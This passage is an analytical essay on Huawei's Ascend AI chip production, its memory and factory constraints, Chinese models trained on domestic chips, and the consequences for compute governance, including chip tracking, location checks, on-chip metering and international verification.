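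Huawei's own numbers are broadly consistent with this. It expects about $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. For 1.5 million chips, that is an average of $8,000 each, down from roughly $9,200 in 2025. A lower average makes sense if half of the chips have cheaper memory. Huawei also reported more than 1,000 installed 910C "supernodes", according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). Each supernode links up to 384 chips, so 1,000 full supernodes would contain 384,000 chips.

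These estimates also show why Huang and McGuire view Huawei so differently. Huawei can lead the Chinese market while producing less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, because Nvidia sells most of its chips elsewhere.

### Factories, yield and memory

MERICS expects the capacity of SMIC, the contract chipmaker, to hold back every Chinese AI chip designer. SemiAnalysis disagrees in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. It put SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and better chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and expected Ascend production to need at most 20,000. Until then, Huawei had relied heavily on nearly three million dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) that TSMC made for it illicitly in 2023 and 2024.

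There is little evidence on yield. Mizuho estimated about 30% at SMIC in 2025. Epoch AI reports that Huawei went from dies of about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the 950, probably to improve yield. In a simple yield model, a 30% yield at the larger size implies 0.18 defects per square centimetre. At that defect density, the smaller die would yield about 48%. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so each wafer would produce about 2.7 times as many working dies, but the new chip has less computing power than the one it replaces.

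High-bandwidth memory is the tightest constraint for now. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms stockpiled around 13 million stacks before the US restrictions, and it expects this reserve to run out in 2026. Huawei will then depend on smuggling and on Chinese producers, mainly CXMT. In Epoch AI's model, CXMT's production of this memory grows from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028, but Huawei's share shrinks as Cambricon and others compete for supply. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as it got domestically in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

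This weakens the argument for guaranteed buyers, at least in the short run. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so additional orders don't increase its output. The money may help pay for future factories, and the added users may improve the software, but both take years. Meanwhile, the restrictions on Nvidia immediately reduce the computing power available in China. The H200s that Nvidia was holding in August have more than half the computing power of all the AI chips Huawei will make in 2026.

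Bernstein Research is far more optimistic, projecting that domestic chip capacity will exceed Chinese demand by 2028, according to Forkast. Its forecasts may be too optimistic. It expected Nvidia's share of the Chinese market to fall to 8% in 2026, but IDC measured 34% for the first half. The two may count the market differently. Demand is also growing fast. Chen reports that China's average daily token use nearly quadrupled between December 2025 and June 2026.

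### Performance and software

On paper, an Ascend 950DT does about half as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, with slightly faster memory. Actual performance is often worse than the specifications suggest. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performed 60% as well as an H100, although its TPP is about 80% as high.

Huawei is improving faster than it had planned. In September 2026 it moved the Ascend 960DT up from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year (李, 2026, *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*). That chip should roughly match the H100 and H200 in 8-bit arithmetic. But Nvidia is improving too, and Epoch AI expects its lead in performance per chip to widen from about 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027.

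At the same event, Huawei said its new connection technology raises utilisation in clusters of 100,000 chips from 20% to 35%. Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical computing capacity that does useful work on the model, so the improvement would have the same effect as adding 75% more chips. No outside test has confirmed the claim. Huawei also reports just over 5,000 monthly active developers in the community for CANN, its programming system, while Nvidia reports millions of CUDA developers.

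Forced adoption is most likely to help by improving the chips' software. Epoch AI, which is otherwise pessimistic about Huawei, describes a possible feedback loop in which Chinese AI companies find faults in Huawei's CANN software, Huawei fixes them, and the chips become more attractive. It thinks this loop is at an early stage. DeepSeek tried and failed to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

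### Models trained on domestic chips

More recent training runs have gone better. In December 2026 China Telecom released Xing4.1-Preview, a model with 285 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active at a time. It trained the model entirely on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs, according to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026). Engineers from China Telecom and Huawei raised training speed by 15% to 30% by changing the model's design to suit the chip, which is relatively weak at some kinds of calculation. Meituan, best known for food delivery, had finished training LongCat-2.0 on 50,000 domestic accelerators in June. ByteDance has also completed the main training stage of its Seed-OSS models on domestic chips.

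Chinese chips can now train large models, but it is less clear whether they can do so at a competitive cost and at the largest scale. China Telecom's cluster has the equivalent of about 6,500 H100s. McGuire put xAI's Colossus, the largest data centre operating in December 2025, at around 275,000. China Telecom is a state-owned carrier with good reason to show that domestic chips work, and it livestreamed part of the training for three days.

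Chi and Xu report that in December 2026 Yan Junjie, the founder of the AI company MiniMax, scored his own new model, M4, at 50 out of 100 and named limited computing power as the biggest constraint in building it. DeepSeek has said much the same about its own models, which supports Yan's explanation even though a founder might prefer it to others. Yan's team also redesigned the model to save computing power, so that only about 0.2% of the data enters its calculations. He didn't say whether more Nvidia chips or more domestic ones would have solved the problem.

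### DeepSeek's planned cluster

DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Huawei's specification for the chip is 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its 1,024-chip system has a rating of about a million trillion, which agrees, though both numbers come from Huawei. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion, so:

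160,000 × 1,000 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 81,000 H100-equivalents

This probably understates the cluster's value to DeepSeek, which wants it for inference and has no current plans to train on it. Memory speed often matters more in inference, and at 4 terabytes per second each, the chips would have the combined memory bandwidth of about 191,000 H100s.

DeepSeek may have difficulty getting the Ascend 950DTs it ordered. The order equals half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and the installation schedule depends on Huawei's output. DeepSeek also has competition from abroad. The first 950DT cluster, which opened in November, is for overseas customers, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026).

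Huawei's output in 2027 should do a lot to settle the dispute over supply, because the stockpile of foreign memory will be gone. If Huawei ships well over 1.5 million chips, and teardowns show Chinese high-bandwidth memory in most of them, then McGuire and Epoch AI have underestimated it. If output stalls, or teardowns still show Korean memory, the controls are still limiting what Huawei can make. The best evidence of the chips' quality would be a Chinese developer with free access to Nvidia's chips choosing Ascends for its largest training run.

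## What Chinese chip self-reliance means for compute governance

Compute governance means governing AI by tracking, allocating or restricting the chips and data centres it needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that this is feasible because computing power is detectable, excludable (an owner or supplier can deny it to others), quantifiable and produced by a concentrated supply chain. Data, algorithms and trained models are much easier to copy and hide. At the time, one manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC, made most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Nvidia designed most of those used in data centres. As China builds its own AI chips, outsiders can still find large data centres, but Washington loses some of its power to decide who gets chips.

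### Finding and counting the chips

A large AI data centre is hard to hide, whoever designed its chips. Sastry and colleagues estimate that 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Chinese data centres may become slightly easier to spot, since domestic chips need more electricity for the same output. An operator could still put a cluster underground or inside another industrial site, and satellite images don't show what the computers are doing.

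Public knowledge of China's AI computing capacity is poor. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that its dataset of about 500 large AI systems, compiled from company announcements, supercomputer rankings and web searches, captures only 10% to 20% of China's AI computing power. Its coverage of the United States is about the same, so most of the gap reflects how little companies everywhere disclose. But the dataset contains only about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for China. It also includes only 8,000 of the 310,000 H100-generation Nvidia chips that ByteDance reportedly owned at the end of 2024.

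Chinese announcements often leave out the type and number of chips, or give one total for several sites. After Washington sanctioned several Chinese supercomputing organisations, China released less information, and in 2022 it stopped submitting machines to the Top500, the international ranking of supercomputers. Pilz and colleagues think the sanctions probably caused the change. Intelligence agencies presumably know more than the public, but a treaty would need evidence that governments can show each other.

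Counting chips also becomes harder when Huawei replaces Nvidia. Nvidia publishes quarterly accounts, which outsiders can use to check how much it sells to China. Huawei is privately held and discloses less, and estimates of China's 2025 output differed by a factor of about four.

Once someone has a reliable count, the same arithmetic works for any company's chips. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a global "Compute Pause Button" that would block training runs above a set number of operations. They mention 10^25 operations as a possible initial ceiling. DeepSeek's planned cluster of 160,000 Ascend 950DTs would perform up to 10^15 8-bit operations per second per chip. At the 35% utilisation that Huawei claims for very large clusters, it would reach the ceiling in about two days:

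10^25 ÷ (160,000 × 10^15 × 0.35) ≈ 179,000 seconds

DeepSeek has no current plans to train on this cluster, but one Chinese site without any American chips could cross the threshold easily.

### Who can refuse whom

The US government can block the sale of an Nvidia chip and, since November 2026, many overseas rentals. It has no such control over a Huawei Ascend chip in Inner Mongolia. It can only restrict what Huawei's suppliers need, mainly chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory, and these restrictions take longer to work. The December 2024 memory controls have taken about two years to reach their full effect because of Chinese stockpiles.

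The supply chain has also become less concentrated worldwide. In China, inspectors would still have only a few factories to watch, mainly those of SMIC and CXMT, but they would need Beijing's permission to enter. Access matters because, according to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), it is much easier to monitor chip production than to find chips after they are sold.

The reported draft plan for a national computing network shows how far American influence could shrink. It sets a target of 80% local core technology, which would leave at most 20% for US and all other foreign suppliers combined. The US share of the computing power could be higher or lower than 20%. If officials counted chips, and a fifth were H200s and the rest Ascend 950s with half the computing power each, the H200s would provide a third of the total (0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4)). If the foreign fifth consisted of networking equipment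 and other parts, American chips would provide none of the computing power.

### Location checks and other hardware mechanisms

In the United States, the most advanced proposal for tracking chips is the Chip Security Act, which Congress is considering as part of the annual defence bill. It would require some way of detecting whether exported AI chips are diverted to places such as China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options are inspections, company attestations and location pings.

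A location ping uses a chip's response time to limit how far away it can be. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, that rules out China, because even Hainan island is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer without extracting the key. The estimate is rough but usually good enough to identify a country. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reports that Alphabet uses something similar to track its own AI chips.

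The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

Inspections have a simpler weakness. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill mentions "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, so a company could move chips before the inspectors arrived. Rehman has no legal training, but this point doesn't require legal expertise.

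The US can't use these location checks on Huawei's chips. A chip can respond to a ping only if its designer has given it a secret key and the necessary firmware, and only Huawei can do that for an Ascend. BIS warned in May 2025 that Ascends probably fall under US export law, but that doesn't let it change their firmware. The checks also show only where a chip is, not what it is doing, so an H200 that a Chinese company bought legally would pass even if the company used it for a prohibited training run.

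Other mechanisms would monitor or limit use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 of them by technical readiness and finds that those most useful for a treaty are the least mature. One design, which has no working prototype, would put thousands of small security blocks on each chip. Each block would hold an allowance that falls as the chip works. When the allowance ran out, the chip would stop until an authority issued a new signed licence. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up only 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

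| Method | What it can reveal | Readiness, according to Ansari | What it would need in China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud billing records | Who rented which chips, and for how long | Deployable now | Cooperation from cloud companies |
| Workload classification | Whether a job looks like AI training | Deployable now if operators cooperate | Data on power, networks and chip activity |
| Electricity monitoring | Whether a large cluster is running | Deployable now, but imprecise | Access to meters, or infrared images |
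| On-chip metering | How many operations a chip has done | Needs research and development | Huawei to redesign its chips |

The first three methods work outside the chip and should carry over to Ascends with little change, but they are easier to fool. Software classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested them against an operator disguising the work. As a last resort, Barnett suggests that countries could disconnect their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that they have no power. That would work on any chip, but the owner would lose the use of the chip.

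### The H20 backdoor dispute

Chinese officials already distrust American hardware controls. In May 2025, US Representative Bill Foster told Reuters that much of the technology for tracking chips was already built into Nvidia's products, and that he wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. When the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia that July over alleged backdoors in the H20, its notice cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and experts' claims that Nvidia's location and remote-shutdown technology was mature. The regulator asked Nvidia to explain and provide supporting documents, but published no evidence of a backdoor. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors or kill switches.

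The accusation may have been partly a pretext, since Chinese officials were already discouraging H20 purchases. But the proposals the CAC cited were real, and a Chinese security official would have good reason to worry about a chip that a foreign government could locate or switch off. If Congress makes such features compulsory, Beijing will have a stronger argument for buying domestic chips, which American checks can't cover.

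Both governments would trust a mechanism only if both could inspect it. Ansari proposes tamper-evident hardware, modeled on the seals that nuclear inspectors use. An owner could still interfere with it, but inspectors would see the damage. Some designs would use open-source security chips, which Chinese and American engineers could both examine. The engineers would also need to confirm that the factory had built the chips as designed.

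### Beijing's own lever

The power to deny Chinese developers access to compute is shifting from Washington to Beijing. Officials reportedly control who gets scarce chips, and state-owned carriers would run most of the planned national network. The carriers could require customers to identify themselves, record how many chip-hours each one uses and refuse training runs. If Beijing wanted to limit AI development, it could do much of the enforcement this way, without special hardware.

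So far Beijing has used these powers for industrial policy. The reported rules concern whose chips a company buys, and none limits the size or type of model it can train. Enforcement is also uneven, since public institutions have continued to buy restricted Nvidia chips. Private companies are harder to control. Alibaba, for instance, designs its own chips and runs its own data centres. Central procurement would also do little to reassure other countries unless they could check the records themselves, because the same agencies would be promoting Chinese AI and reporting on its limits.

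### Ascend sales abroad

Exports of Chinese chips would extend the problem to other countries. In September 2026, Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei for a government AI project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million). According to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*, state-linked Telekom Malaysia would manage the project, and the chip under evaluation was the Ascend 910C. If it chose Huawei, Malaysia would be the first foreign government known to pick Chinese accelerators over American ones. It had not announced a decision, according to Wang's *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (2026).

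Сизов (2026), in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*, reports that Huawei is also bidding to build an AI data centre for Egypt's government and that the Trump administration is working on a counter-offer.

The quantities would be modest. If Malaysia spent the whole budget on chips at Huawei's average 2025 price of about $9,200, it would get around 54,000. The real number would be lower because buildings, networks and power would take much of the money. Still, 54,000 chips would be about an eighth of the 910Cs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so large exports would leave Chinese customers short.

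The political effect could be larger, because Washington's threat to withhold Nvidia chips from a country that ignores its rules is weaker if that country has another supplier. The November 2026 rule requiring licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia probably makes Huawei's offer more attractive there. An international registry of chips would then need data from Huawei as well as Nvidia, though Malaysia could allow inspections on its own territory without asking Beijing.

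### How long the American lever will last

People who want strong limits on AI tend to treat US control over chips as temporary and argue for using it soon. Al Ramiah and colleagues want to build their pause system before the opportunity ends, "possibly within just a few years". Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours a halt to frontier AI, recommends acting early because people may not recognise the point of no return. But Ansari estimates that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If chip companies started now, it would be in general use between 2032 and 2034, when China may have many more chips of its own.

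Washington could instead relax its export controls in return for China accepting limits and inspections. But Beijing let in few H200s when Washington offered them, so access to Nvidia chips might not win many concessions. China would value chipmaking machines and memory more, but selling them would permanently give up Washington's leverage.

A more optimistic view for Washington is that its leverage will last as long as chipmaking tools and memory stay restricted. Epoch AI supports this view with its estimate that relying on Chinese memory would by itself limit Huawei to about 1% of Nvidia's computing power. That limit is less reassuring for anyone trying to prevent a particular dangerous model, because 1% of Nvidia's output would still be about a million H100-equivalents in 2028. Barnett estimates that a frontier training run needs 10,000 to 100,000 chips. He also cites estimates that better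 algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years.

The controls may also be making themselves less effective by speeding up China's push for domestic chips. Sastry and colleagues report this concern, but also the counterargument that China was seeking chip independence long before October 2022. Del Sozzo and colleagues expect the performance gap to close eventually whatever Washington does, because export controls have rarely stopped technology from spreading in the long run. Even if the controls did speed up China's push, lifting them now might not reverse it, because Chinese companies have already invested in domestic chips.

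The United States can also give up its leverage over China's compute too early if it overestimates how many chips China can make. A December letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) quotes press reports that White House officials, when they approved H200 sales, relied on forecasts that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate is 430,000. If Epoch AI is right, Washington loosened its controls partly because it overestimated Huawei's output.

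On any of these views, an agreement to limit AI development seems to need China's consent. Barnett argues that a country that slows down alone risks falling behind, so lasting restraint requires each side to verify what the other is doing. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, likewise want an internationally verified "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to halt AI development on demand. US export controls could reduce how many Chinese chips such a system had to cover, and perhaps give Beijing a reason to negotiate, but they can't show what the remaining chips are doing. Military data centres would be the hardest to verify, since neither government is likely to welcome inspectors there.

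The clearest evidence that US export controls had failed would be a Chinese model, trained entirely on domestic chips, that matched the best American models of the same month. If Chinese developers remained far behind through 2028 and kept blaming a memory shortage, the case for long-lasting controls would be much stronger. Researchers could test whether controls speed their own decline by comparing Chinese investment in chip factories before and after each change in US rules. Purchases would be a worse measure because too many other pressures affect them. The prospects for joint verification are easier to test. Each government could let the other's engineers try to cheat a monitoring system on a small cluster, with Nvidia chips in one country's cluster and Ascend chips in the other's. If Beijing refused even that, a treaty based on computing power would have little chance, however long the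 export controls lasted.
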